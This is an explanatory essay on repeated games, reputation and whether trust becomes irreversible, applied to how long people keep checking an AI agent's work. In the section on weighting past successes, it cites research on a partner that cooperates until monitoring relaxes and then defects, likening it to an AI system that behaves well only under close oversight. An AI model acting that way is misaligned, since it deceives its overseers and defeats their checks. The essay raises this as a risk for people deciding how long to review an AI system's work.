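# Does repeated cooperation make trust irreversible? The evidence, and what it means for working with AI systems

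## What it would mean for trust to be irreversible

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's choices because one expects that party to cooperate. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), which draws on research into human teamwork, describes trust as changing with a partner's behaviour, with feedback and with attempts at repair. Economists and political scientists often study such changes through repeated games, in which the same parties face the same decision many times and can react to earlier rounds.

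In the strong sense, trust is irreversible if early cooperation between two parties settles how far they trust each other later, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod came close to this claim in *The Evolution of Cooperation* with what he called a ratchet. He argued that once reciprocity is established in a population, even a cluster of exploiters cannot displace it, so cooperation tends to go up and not down. His claim is narrower because it is about cooperation in a population rather than trust between two parties, and the only threat it covers is a group of exploiters.

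The strong claim matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on an AI system. Suppose a software firm reviews every change that an AI coding agent proposes, sees a month of good work, and then lets the agent merge its changes unread. If the strong claim holds, the firm's only real chance to decide was during that month, because the reviewers will not go back to reading the changes no matter what the agent does later. If trust is merely slow to change, the firm will leave the changes unread for too long after the agent gets worse, but will eventually correct itself. Trusting the agent by mistake does far more harm in the first case, so the firm should review its work for much longer before it stops.

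### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Axelrod's version, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

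Experimenters have used many different stakes. To compare them, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, rescaled the payoffs so that joint cooperation is worth 1 and joint defection 0. Two positive numbers then describe the whole game: g, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector.

| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
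|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −ℓ |
| You defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Subtracting $1 from each of Axelrod's payoffs and dividing by 2 gives g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. Cooperating requires trust because a player who cooperates loses ℓ if the partner defects, while a player who defects never gets less than 0.

In a repeated game, the continuation probability, δ, is the chance that the game goes on for another round. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so 2 rounds at δ = 0.5 and 10 at δ = 0.9. A low δ has the same effect as impatience, because both make future rounds count for less and so give a player more reason to defect now. When players are patient enough, Dal Bó and Fréchette note, both cooperation and defection can be equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither player gains by departing alone. The same payoffs and the same δ can therefore go with two different stable outcomes. Early events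 might determine which one occurs, but this result does not show that they do.

In the trust game, only the first player risks losing money. Two players start with $10 each. The first sends any part of hers to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second returns as much or as little as he likes. In an example from the teaching site EconPort (2006), the first player sends everything, leaving her with nothing and her partner with $40. If he returns between $10 and $30, neither is worse off than at the start, but he can also keep it all. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the game to rule out reputation, binding contracts and threats of punishment as reasons for sending money. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, describe it as in effect a one-sided prisoner's dilemma.

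Dealings with software roughly fit the same model. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats a customer and a virtual sales agent as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent cooperates when it recommends products that match the preferences the customer has revealed, and defects when it pushes more expensive products or warranties. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the agent, and defects by going to a human adviser instead. The model fits least well when the agent makes a mistake, because the payoffs account for bad recommendations that come from a goal at odds with the customer's, but not for those that come from incompetence.

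### Cooperation, trust and reliance

Cooperation is the act of choosing the option that leaves both sides better off if both choose it. Trust is a willingness based on an expectation. Reliance means acting on another party's work or advice, whether or not one trusts that party. The three often occur together, so people use the words interchangeably, but each can occur without the others.

We can rely on something without trusting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but she hasn't been betrayed. An engineer who uses a model's code only after testing every line is in much the same position.

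Axelrod's best-known case of cooperation without trust comes from the trenches of the First World War. Small units faced each other for long periods, and soldiers on each side avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Each side left the other's ration wagons alone because shelling them would have brought shells down on its own. Axelrod concluded that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". A soldier fetching water under enemy guns arguably came close to trusting the other side, since he was exposed and expected restraint. But the soldiers could not stop watching, because the arrangement worked only if each side would notice a breach and answer it. A purer case of cooperation without trust is a player who cooperates on principle while fully expecting the other to defect.

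Trust can exist without cooperation. If the first player in the trust game sends $10 and gets nothing back, she trusted a partner who did not cooperate. Trust can also exist without reliance, since someone may be willing to leave the house keys with a neighbour but never need to.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trusted, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the main positions. Annette Baier defines trust as relying on someone's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley defines it as relying on a commitment the other has made. Karen Jones holds that we can only rely on machinery, but that agents, "natural or artificial", are suitable to trust. A definition based on exposure and expectation is less demanding than any of these. Readers who agree with Baier can treat findings on trust in AI systems as findings on reliance and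 still ask whether that reliance is reversible.

### Two ways to measure it

What people say they believe about the other party cannot simply be used as a measure of their willingness to be exposed. In a well-known test, *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues combined a survey with two experiments and found that the standard questions about trust predicted how trustworthy people were much better than how trusting they were. The wording may be the reason, since answers to other questions, put to a large sample of German households, did track how much people sent in a trust game.

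The other method is to count how often someone pays to find out what their partner did. Perret and colleagues, whose formal models treat trust as reduced monitoring, propose this measure. It requires no access to anyone's inner states, so it works for both people and language models. It also separates trust from cooperation, since a player can cooperate in every round while checking every round. The measure fits the ordinary meaning of trust, too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a man has stopped trusting his friend if he follows the friend's car all the way home to make sure he goes straight there. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car isn't checking, because it limits the possible loss without monitoring the driver.

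However, people can check less for reasons other than trust. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which investors in a trust game looked at information about their partner less often once they had to pay for it, and less often still in later rounds. The first drop is a response to price, while the later decline looks like growing trust, although boredom would produce it too. Checking AI systems is often time-consuming, because finding out whether an agent has really done what one wanted can take nearly as long as doing the task. A difference in checking rates is therefore evidence about trust only when checking takes the same money, time and effort on both sides, and the evidence is stronger if people's stated beliefs are measured too.

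### Four claims that look alike

"Trust, once built, is hard to undo" can mean at least four things. Trust may be slow to change, so that moving it takes a lot of new evidence. It may be path-dependent, so that the later outcome depends on early events even when present conditions are the same. It may show hysteresis, which means that cooperation continues under conditions too poor to have started it, or that after a breach it doesn't restart under conditions that once sustained it. Or it may be irreversible, so that no later event can end it. The firm with the coding agent could tell these apart by looking at its own reviewers.

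| Claim | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to change | The agent's work gets worse and checking creeps back up over many tasks | One bad task brings full checking back at once |
| Path-dependent | Two teams had different first months; with the same agent and the same costs, they still check at different rates years later | The two rates converge |
| Hysteresis | Reviewers stop checking when errors fall to 1 in 100 and start again only when errors reach 5 in 100 | They stop and start at the same error rate |
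| Irreversible | Checking stays low after every breach the reviewers see, however grave | One breach after which full checking returns |

Slow change is easily mistaken for irreversibility. Two teams whose checking rates are still converging will look path-dependent if they are measured only once, so the test has to follow the gap over time. A delayed reaction can also be mistaken for hysteresis. If errors rise quickly and reviewers react late, the threshold at which they resume checking will seem higher than if errors had risen slowly.

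Selection is a separate problem, because pairs that cooperate early may consist of people who would have cooperated anyway. Their early cooperation would then predict later trust without causing any of it. To show path dependence, an experimenter has to randomly assign pairs to good and bad starts.

Irreversibility is by far the hardest of the four to establish. A single reversal refutes it as a general claim, but no number of survived breaches can prove it, because the next breach might end the trust. Researchers can demonstrate it outright only in a model, by writing rules that allow no way out of a state. Perret and colleagues wrote such a rule for the opposite case, in which a player who catches a trusted partner defecting never relaxes again. They list this as one of the model's limits, since real relationships can recover.

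Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires belief. Some hold that trusting someone involves believing that they will come through, and a belief should give way when the facts turn against it. Others say belief is not essential, because a person who trusts a friend may set aside signs of the friend's guilt, which belief alone would not justify. If they are right, trust can outlast the evidence for it, but it can still be lost.

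Recent work on AI shows how easily the four claims can be confused. Zhou, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics*, report that conversations between people and AI systems settle into "trust basins", regions of high trust that an interaction enters and then tends to stay near. They claim that an established relationship resists passing disturbances, which may sound like irreversibility but is compatible with slow change or hysteresis. The evidence is limited even for that claim. The researchers sampled 2,400 dialogues from a Chinese dataset, with about 14,700 turns in total, or roughly six per dialogue, and used language models to infer the level of trust from the text. Trust scores clustered and their average drifted upward, but the researchers did not disturb a trusting pair to see whether its trust recovered, so the clusters cannot distinguish between the four claims.

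### Slow change without irreversibility

A simple calculation shows how a long record can make trust nearly immovable in the short run and leave it fully reversible. A user wants to estimate how often an AI system completes a task correctly. She starts from even odds, with what statisticians call a Beta(1,1) prior: every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so her first estimate is 0.5. After s successes and f failures the estimate is

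(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

After 20 successes the estimate is 21/22, or 0.955, and one failure lowers it to 21/23, or 0.913. After 200 successes it is 0.995, and one failure lowers it only to 0.990, about an eighth of the earlier drop. If she has decided to check everything whenever the estimate is below 0.9, she will go back to checking after two failures in a row on the short record, but only after 22 in a row on the long one.

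None of this is irreversible, since two hundred failures would bring the estimate back to exactly 0.5. The effect of early experience also fades. If one user starts with 20 successes and another with 20 failures, their estimates are 0.955 and 0.045. If both then watch the same system get 900 of the next 1,000 tasks right, their estimates end at 0.901 and 0.882, although comparing them early on would have suggested path dependence.

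The slowness comes from counting a success from long ago as heavily as one from this morning. That is a poor choice if the system may have changed since then, for instance because its developer has replaced the underlying model. Suppose the user instead multiplies the weight of all past results by 0.95 each time a new one comes in. Two hundred successes then carry the weight of about 20. Her estimate levels off at 0.955, and one failure cuts it to 0.909, about nine times the drop with equal weights. Fourteen failures in a row now bring her estimate below 0.5, whereas with equal weights 200 failures only brought it down to 0.5. Recovery is also faster, because a failure loses half its weight after 14 more tasks.

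Both versions assume that the system fails at random, at a rate that does not depend on whether anyone is checking. Perret and colleagues discuss a partner that violates this assumption by cooperating until the other side relaxes and then defecting. They compare it to an AI system that behaves well only under close oversight. Two hundred successes under full checking provide very little evidence about what such a partner will do on the first unchecked task. A single defection would reveal what kind of partner it is, but the formula counts it as one failure in 201.

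The estimate also changes only when the user sees a new result. A user who reaches 0.995 and stops checking results will still be at 0.995 a year later, whatever the system has done since.

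## Models in which early cooperation shapes later cooperation

A user who counts successes and failures assumes that the other party succeeds at a fixed but unknown rate. Players in a repeated game have a harder problem, because the other party has a plan that may depend on what they do. In several game-theoretic models, the first few rounds affect cooperation long afterwards because they change what the players believe about each other, what they can still undo, or which ways of working together they have discovered.

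### The belief needed to start

Suppose a player expects her partner to follow one of two strategies. Either he plays grim trigger, which means that he cooperates until the first defection and never again, or he defects in every round. She puts the chance of grim trigger at p, and she chooses between the same two strategies herself. Her expected payoffs over the whole game are:

| Her strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
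|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Two grim-trigger players earn 1 a round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If she plays grim trigger against a partner who always defects, she loses ℓ once and earns nothing afterwards. If she always defects against grim trigger, she collects 1 + g once and then nothing. Grim trigger is at least as good for her when

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

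Provided that δ is at least g/(1 + g), this holds whenever p is at least

p* = ℓ / (ℓ + 1/(1 − δ) − 1 − g).

At a lower δ, no belief is high enough. Economists call p* the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because defecting is the better choice at every belief between 0 and p*. When g = ℓ = 1, the formula simplifies to (1 − δ)/δ. A player then needs to be certain that her partner will cooperate at δ = 0.5, but a belief of 1/3 is enough at δ = 0.75, and 1/9 is enough at δ = 0.9.

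Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends only on g and δ, but the loss ℓ strongly affects whether players will risk starting to cooperate. If ℓ rises from 1 to 4 while g stays at 1, the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium is still 0.5, but at δ = 0.75 the belief needed doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, therefore propose a stricter threshold for δ that takes into account what a player gets when the other defects, and argue that it is a better guide to how likely cooperation is. Their criterion, risk dominance, favours cooperation in this two-strategy game when a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy would do better to cooperate. With g = ℓ = 1, that requires a δ above 2/3.

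### Cooperation that outlasts the conditions it began in

With g = ℓ = 1 as before, suppose two players each believe there is a 0.4 chance that the other plays grim trigger. Both start by cooperating if (1 − δ)/δ is at most 0.4, which requires a δ of at least about 0.71. If both cooperate in the first round, each player's belief rises from 0.4 to 1, because a partner who always defects would have defected. From then on, a player expects 1/(1 − δ) from continuing to cooperate and 2 from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is at least 0.5.

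A pair will therefore keep cooperating when δ is between 0.5 and 0.71, but will not start cooperating in that range. Suppose two pairs play at δ = 0.6 today. One pair met when δ was 0.8 and has cooperated ever since. The other has just met, and its players defect because at 0.6 they would need a belief of 0.67 to cooperate. Both pairs have the same payoffs, δ and opinions of strangers. This hysteresis also makes the outcome path-dependent.

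If δ drops below 0.5, however, defecting yields a higher payoff whether the pair has cooperated for 2 rounds or 2,000, because past rounds do not enter the comparison. Laboratory subjects seem to learn this. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell with experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium. The drop must also be unexpected, or the players would not have cooperated before it. If both know that δ will fall below 0.5 in round 50, they will defect in that round, so they have nothing to protect by cooperating in round 49, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1.

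If δ later returns to 0.9, the pair still does not resume cooperating, but only because players using grim trigger never cooperate again after a defection. The modeller chose that strategy, and a more lenient one would let the players try again.

The jump in belief is also unrealistic. One cooperative round proves a partner's intentions only because the model leaves out partners who cooperate at first but plan to defect later.

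### Starting small

A player who doubts her partner can lower the stakes until she finds out more. Suppose δ = 0.75 and g = ℓ = 1, but she thinks there is only a 5% chance that her partner is trustworthy. At normal stakes she needs a belief of 1/3, so she will not cooperate. Now let the first round count for only a fraction ε of the normal stakes, with full stakes from the second round on if both cooperate. If an untrustworthy partner would defect in that first round, cooperating is worth the risk as long as

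ε ≤ pδ/(1 − δ) = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

A first round at 15% of normal stakes is small enough, and for any belief above zero, some ε works. Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, reached the same conclusion in a much richer model, where both players have doubts and they choose the stakes together. Each player has a type, which is a fixed disposition that the other player cannot see. Watson found that cooperation between "good" types is viable however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

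An untrustworthy partner may not defect in the low-stakes round. If he knows that full stakes come next, he would rather cooperate once and defect when he gains more from it. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes this problem for a manager with a new employee. She would like a bad employee to shirk while his projects are unimportant, but if she promotes people quickly, he will wait to shirk until his projects are important.

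In their model, the manager sets a level of trust between 0 and 1 in each period. If the employee cooperates, both gain in proportion to the level. If he betrays her, he takes a one-off gain and she suffers a loss, both also in proportion to the level, and the relationship ends. Only he knows how large his gain would be. He is a good type if the gain is no larger than the value of cooperating forever at a constant level, and a bad type otherwise. Every bad type eventually betrays her, so her choice of levels affects only when he does it and how much she loses.

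A simplified version shows how slowly the stakes have to rise. Let g = 1, let the stakes grow by a constant factor r each round, and let the manager cooperate until the employee defects. If the stakes are now 1, the employee gets 2 by betraying her at once. If he cooperates this round and betrays her in the next, he gets 1 now and 2r a round later, worth 1 + 2δr in total. Waiting is better when r is greater than 1/(2δ). If waiting one round is no better than betraying her at once, neither is waiting several, because he faces the same comparison in every round.

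| Betrayer's δ | He strikes at once if stakes grow by less than | Rounds to climb from 1% to full stakes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67% a round | 10 |
| 0.4 | 25% a round | 21 |
| 0.45 | 11% a round | 44 |
| 0.49 | 2% a round | about 228 |

An impatient betrayer can be exposed with little loss. With δ = 0.3, he betrays immediately if the stakes rise by 50% each round, but if they double each round, he waits until they are at or near their maximum. The more patient he is, the longer the manager must keep projects small to catch him early, and that delay also hurts good employees.

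Someone with δ = 0.9 won't betray his partner before the top of any rising ladder. With g = 1 he won't betray her there either, because cooperating forever is worth 10 to him and betraying her is worth only 2. Hua and Watson would count him as a good type. But if the top of the ladder offers a different kind of temptation, where betrayal brings him 13 times what a round of cooperation does (g = 12), he will take it, even though he behaved on the lower rungs exactly as a partner who would refuse on principle would have. A long record of cooperation at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of how someone will act at high stakes. Halac's *Relationship Building*, a model of consultants and their clients, has a similar feature. The partners start with low-risk, low-return projects and move up, and the chance of a break-up falls over time but may jump when they take on a riskier project.

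The manager also has to stick to her schedule. In the equilibria Watson examined in his work on commitment, the types separate quickly. He contrasts this with his *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), where partners who can revise their plans still start small but the types take longer to separate. In the example of the new employee, one reason is that the manager no longer wants to keep the remaining employees on trivial work once most of the bad types have gone. An employee who expects her to abandon the schedule early has a reason to keep cooperating until she does. In Hua and Watson's model, she can rewrite the plan whenever she likes. As the periods become very short, the possible outcomes converge on a single path, on which the stakes start low and rise gradually to their maximum.

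Starting small can make sense even if nobody has bad intentions. Hua and Watson cite a model by Rauch and Watson in which both sides have the same information and neither knows whether the partnership will work. A small project tests the supplier's ability. An incompetent supplier cannot choose to delay failing until the stakes are higher, so raising the stakes quickly does not undermine the test, although the buyer may still raise them before she has learned enough. Someone who widens an AI agent's permissions in stages may have to test for bad intentions and incompetence at the same time.

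When the stakes rise slowly enough, early cooperation justifies later trust because players disposed to defect have already left. But all these models assume that a player's disposition never changes. If a partner has become less patient since the early rounds, their earlier cooperation no longer justifies trusting them.

### Partners who can leave

Everything so far assumes that a player who cheats loses something, but he may lose nothing if he can leave and find a new partner who doesn't know what he did. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray in which members of a community meet at random, learn nothing about a new partner's past, and can leave a partner at any time. Some members care only about the present.

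This example uses g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 and ignores the short-sighted people. If every new relationship starts at full stakes, someone who cheats each partner once and moves on earns 1.5 a round, while someone who stays loyal earns 1. If new partners instead play their first round at a fraction ε of full stakes, staying earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 over the current round and the next, and cheating earns 1.5 + 0.9ε. After that, the payoffs are the same. Staying earns at least as much as cheating if ε is at most about 0.44, so a cautious first round can deter cheating even though new partners don't know each other's history.

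If two patient strangers could recognise each other, they would have good reason to skip that cautious round, and if everyone skipped it, cheating would again go unpunished. Ghosh and Ray's solution depends on the short-sighted minority. Because any stranger may belong to it, patient people want to begin cautiously to protect themselves, and their caution also punishes anyone who leaves a partner to start again.

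An established relationship is then worth more than a new one, even if the new partner would be just as good. Angelucci and Orzach (2023), in *Searching for Collaboration*, suggest that buyers may similarly hesitate to change suppliers because they would have to build a new relationship from scratch. This is a kind of lock-in, but it doesn't make people trust a partner more than his incentives justify. It would also weaken if new partners could see each other's records, because a cheat could no longer hide his history by changing partners.

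### When players cannot take cooperation back

Axelrod presented his ratchet as a result of how reciprocity spreads, whereas Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, made a ratchet one of the rules of their model. Two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period, and neither can ever lower her level. A higher level lowers the payoff of the player who chooses it and raises the other player's.

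A rule that players can never reduce their cooperation both helps and hinders cooperation. A player cannot exploit her partner by cutting her own contribution, but she cannot punish him that way either. She can only refuse to increase it further. The players therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would then have any future increase left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas credit Thomas Schelling with perhaps being the first to see this, in 1960. They show that if the players cooperate at all on the best symmetric path, the level of cooperation rises in every period and never reaches its limit.

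The limit depends on the shape of the payoffs. In one of their examples, a player's payoff in each period is her partner's level minus half the square of her own. If both choose the level c, each gets c − c²/2, which is largest at c = 1. With δ = 0.8, the best path starts at 0.4 and continues 0.5, 0.556, 0.593. It reaches only about 0.69 by the tenth period and never passes 0.8.

A player who takes a small step of size s at level c gives up about cs in every later period. Her partner's next step benefits her by its full size, but one period later, so it counts for only δ times as much. She will therefore take the step only if the reply is about c/δ times as large as her own step. While c is below 0.8, each reply can be slightly smaller than the step before it, and cooperation levels off. Above 0.8, each reply would have to be larger than the last, and the steps would grow until they overshot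 the efficient level. More patience raises the ceiling, which equals δ in this example, but only perfectly patient players could reach 1. The loss is small here, since two players at 0.8 each get 0.48 a period, compared with 0.5 under full cooperation.

The ceiling disappears if every step up to the efficient level has the same cost and benefit, and steps beyond it bring no benefit. If a step costs half of what it gives the partner and δ = 0.8, the players reach 37.5% of the efficient level in the first period, 61% in the second and 76% in the third, and they approach 100% over time. At the same cost ratio, they never cooperate if δ is 0.5 or less.

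Lockwood and Thomas suggest disarmament as an application, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once a country has destroyed them. They expect the same gradual pattern wherever reversal is possible but very costly. But gradual progress does not by itself prove irreversibility, since governments also cut tariffs gradually and can always raise them again. Lockwood and Thomas point to one explanation for this: after the early cuts, workers leave the protected industry and may lose the skills that made them productive there, which makes a return to protection less attractive.

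Lockwood and Thomas assume, rather than derive, that actions in this model cannot be reversed, and they do not model trust. A country that has dismantled half its missiles might discover that its rival has stopped dismantling. It would no longer expect the rival to cooperate and would dismantle nothing more, but it could not get its missiles back, so it would remain exposed against its will. An observer who measured trust by how many missiles the country had dismantled would wrongly conclude that trust had survived.

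### Routines that depend on what partners learn first

Two partners may trust each other's intentions and still not know what cooperation requires. *Building Routines* (Chassang, 2008) gives the example of a new plant manager who wants the production line running but does not know which repairs her maintenance team should make. If a machine stays broken, she cannot tell whether the team tried a sensible repair that failed or only looked busy.

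In each period of his model, the manager either pays a cost to stay or sits the period out. If she stays, the team benefits and then chooses from whatever actions happen to be available. Productive actions take effort and succeed only some of the time. The rest take none and achieve nothing. The team knows which actions are productive but cannot describe them to the manager until it has taken them.

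At first she has to respond to failure by sometimes sitting out, even when the team has done its best, because otherwise it would never make an effort. Once an action has succeeded, she knows it is productive and can ask for it whenever it is available. She can see whether the team takes it, so she doesn't need to punish the team if the action fails. Relationships are therefore fragile at first but later survive bad luck. She is also less likely to punish a failure if the team followed a familiar procedure than if it tried something new.

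At some point the partners may stop learning. If there are two productive actions and the team reveals the slightly worse one first, the manager would have to go back to punishing honest failures for a while to find the better one. If the difference is small enough, the search is not worth it, and she never finds the better action even though both sides know that it exists. Which action comes first depends on what was available in the early periods, so two identical plants can settle into routines that have no productive action in common. If the difference is large, every partnership that survives eventually finds the better action.

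Chassang derives this path dependence from the players' incentives, without assuming that they misunderstand anything. The lasting result, though, is a way of working together. The manager still sees every action the team takes, so her tolerance of failure does not come from checking less. She forgives a failed repair because she watched the team attempt it, and she would not treat a refusal to attempt it the same way.

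Angelucci and Orzach reach a related result without any hidden knowledge. In the simplest version of their model, two firms can try one new project in each period or repeat an old one. A project costs each firm c, and only one of them gets its value s, which both discover when they first try it. The other firm loses c every time they repeat the project, so it needs a side payment, and nothing obliges its partner to pay. The promise is credible only if the future of the collaboration is worth more than the payment, which requires

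s ≥ c(1 + δ)/δ.

With c = 1 and δ = 1/3, the project must be worth at least 4, although anything above 2 covers the two firms' costs. Suppose the values of new projects follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3. A single company that owned both firms would stop searching when it found a project worth at least about 3.47. The two separate firms must keep searching until they find one worth at least 4, which they then repeat forever. One pair may settle on a project worth 4.1 in the first period, while another rejects several before finding one worth 9.

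Much of that difference is ordinary luck, which a single company would face too. Trust between the firms matters more when they cooperate in several areas. With two areas and the same numbers, cooperation in both can last only if the best projects the firms have found are worth at least 4 on average and at least 3.47 each. A project worth 3.5 would fail on its own, but the firms can sustain it if they also have one worth 4.6, because neither wants to lose the better project by cheating on the worse one. An early success in one area can therefore sustain later cooperation in another.

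Early cooperation can also prevent cooperation in other areas. Angelucci and Orzach (2025) show in *Multi-Project Collaborations* that partners who begin in only a few areas may never expand to all of them, and that partners who begin in all of them may permanently abandon some. While partners are still searching in an area, the chance of a great discovery is part of what they would lose by cheating. Once they settle on a merely good project, they no longer have that chance to lose, and the remaining benefits of the partnership may be too small to sustain cooperation in the other areas.

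This makes relationships much less regular than in Watson's models, where, as Angelucci and Orzach point out, the scope of cooperation can only grow or collapse. In theirs, it can shrink and recover. Partners may use a project for a while and then drop it, or return to one they had abandoned. The effect of patience is also reversed. Patience strengthens the case for starting small if the partner may be a bad type, since a patient bad type is willing to wait, but weakens it if the only problem is whether promises are credible, since patient partners can make large promises from the start.

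### What each model assumes to get lock-in

In each of these models something lasts because of a particular assumption, and it would not last without it.

| Model | What lasts | Assumption that makes it last | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger or always defect | Cooperation at a δ too low to start it | The partner has only two possible strategies, so one good round reveals which he plays | δ falls below g/(1 + g) |
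| Watson | Confidence in a partner who has climbed the ladder | Types never change | A temptation larger than any on the ladder |
| Ghosh and Ray | Attachment to the present partner | Strangers know nothing of each other's past | Newcomers can see each other's records |
| Lockwood and Thomas | The level of cooperation already reached | Nobody can lower it | Nothing, although both players can stop raising it |
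| Chassang | A routine, even an inferior one | The team cannot describe an action before taking it | A cheap way to identify better actions |
| Angelucci and Orzach | The projects the partners settled on | The value of a project never changes | A project loses its value |

Only Lockwood and Thomas's model contains something that no later event can undo, and it is a level of cooperation rather than trust. Complete certainty about a partner would not by itself make trust irreversible. In the grim-trigger example, a player becomes certain of her partner after one good round. If he then defected, Bayes' rule would not determine what she should believe, because she had given his defection a probability of zero. Hua and Watson note a similar gap in their own model, where the equilibrium conditions do not determine beliefs after a move that no player should have made. To make trust irreversible,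 a modeller would have to add a rule that she goes on trusting him anyway, and the irreversibility would come from that rule rather than from their years of cooperation.

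## Models in which trust fades, collapses or stops being tested

In most of the models above, each player sees exactly what the other has done. In practice, people often see less. A diner who gets a bad meal can't tell whether the chef was careless or unlucky, and a firm that no longer inspects its deliveries learns nothing about them. In these cases, how long trust lasts depends heavily on what the truster can still observe.

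### Noisy signals wear a reputation away

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player who faces a new partner in every round. We can picture her as a chef who serves a different diner each evening. She cooks carefully or carelessly, and he orders the full menu or a snack before he knows which. These are the payoffs in the paper's example, with the chef's first:

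| | Diner orders the full menu | Diner orders a snack |
|---|---|---|
| Chef is careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Chef is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The chef's payoff is 1 higher when she cooks carelessly, whatever the diner orders. The diner does better with the full menu than with a snack only if the chance that she cooks carefully is above one half. If they met just once, the chef would be careless, the diner would order a snack, and each would get a payoff of 1.

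Every diner knows how all the earlier meals turned out, but not how the chef cooked them. Suppose a careful meal turns out well 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. Diners think the chef may be either a type that always cooks carefully or a strategic type that does whatever pays best over time. Her reputation is the probability μ that diners assign to her being the always-careful type.

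A bad meal damages her reputation only as far as diners expect the two types to behave differently. If x is the chance that a strategic chef cooks carefully tonight, a bad meal changes μ to

0.2μ / [0.2μ + (0.8 − 0.6x)(1 − μ)].

If her reputation μ starts at 0.5, one bad meal lowers it to 0.29 when x is 0.5, but only to 0.49 when x is 0.99.

Over a long time, μ must converge. A diner who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect his belief to rise or fall on average, since he would already have adjusted it, and a belief that has no expected drift and stays between 0 and 1 eventually converges. If μ converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, diners have stopped learning from the meals, even though they have seen enough of them to tell careful from careless cooking by the share that turn out badly. That is possible only if a strategic chef cooks carefully almost every evening, as the other type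 does.

But a strategic chef in that position would be careless. Diners expect good cooking and order the full menu, and one more bad meal will hardly change what later diners believe or order. Carelessness therefore earns her 1 more tonight and barely reduces her later earnings. Since her carelessness would contradict the diners' expectation, μ cannot settle above 0 if the chef is strategic. Cripps and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium it falls to 0 with probability 1.

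Each lapse does little damage to a chef's reputation, but the damage adds up. If a strategic chef would be careless one evening in ten, the share of bad meals rises from 20% to 26%. A single bad meal lowers a reputation of 0.5 only to 0.43. But over 1,000 evenings, diners see about 260 bad meals instead of 200, which typically lowers the reputation from 0.5 to about 1 in 37,000.

The decline can also be very slow. If she is careless one evening in ten, diners' odds that she is the always-careful type typically fall to a hundredth of their starting value in about 440 evenings. If she is careless one evening in a hundred, the same fall takes about 41,000 evenings, so the restaurant could close long before diners found out.

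Some cooperation can survive the loss of the chef's reputation. Once diners know that she is strategic, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without hidden types, and some of these equilibria include careful cooking. With δ = 0.9, for example, she might cook carefully half the time, regardless of what happened before. Diners would always order the full menu after a good meal, and about 7% of the time after a bad one. That difference is just large enough to make her indifferent between care and carelessness. Diners' orders depend only on the most recent meal, so early cooperation has no lasting effect.

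### When the reputation can last

The result requires that every outcome be possible after both careful and careless cooking, so that no single meal proves which one the chef chose, and that enough meals would reveal it. Diners must also have only one best reply to the always-careful type, and a strategic chef who faced that reply in a single meeting must do better by being careless. If careful cooking were her best choice anyway, she could keep her reputation forever, because diners would have no carelessness to discover.

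Perfect monitoring also changes the result. If diners could watch the kitchen, one careless evening would prove that the chef was strategic, and they could order snacks from then on. She would get 3 once and 1 on every later evening, compared with 2 every evening for staying careful, so she stays careful if δ is at least 0.5. Her reputation then lasts because a single breach would end it, which is close to the opposite of irreversible trust. Diners never find out which type she is, since both types behave the same way. But if the type that diners have in mind cooks carefully only most of the time, one careless evening no longer proves that she is strategic, and her reputation fades again.

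The chef's diners each come once, but in many relationships both parties stay. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to a player with a single long-lived partner whose beliefs she cannot see. This is harder to prove because she might not know when small betrayals would do little to reduce his trust. But if he has come to act as though he were convinced that she is trustworthy, she eventually becomes convinced that he is acting this way, and the earlier argument applies again.

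This seems to conflict with a well-known 1992 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. They showed that if diners initially see any chance that the chef is always careful, a strategic chef who is patient enough can expect an average of almost 2 an evening in every equilibrium. If diners ruled out that possibility, she could get at most 1.67 with the signals used here.

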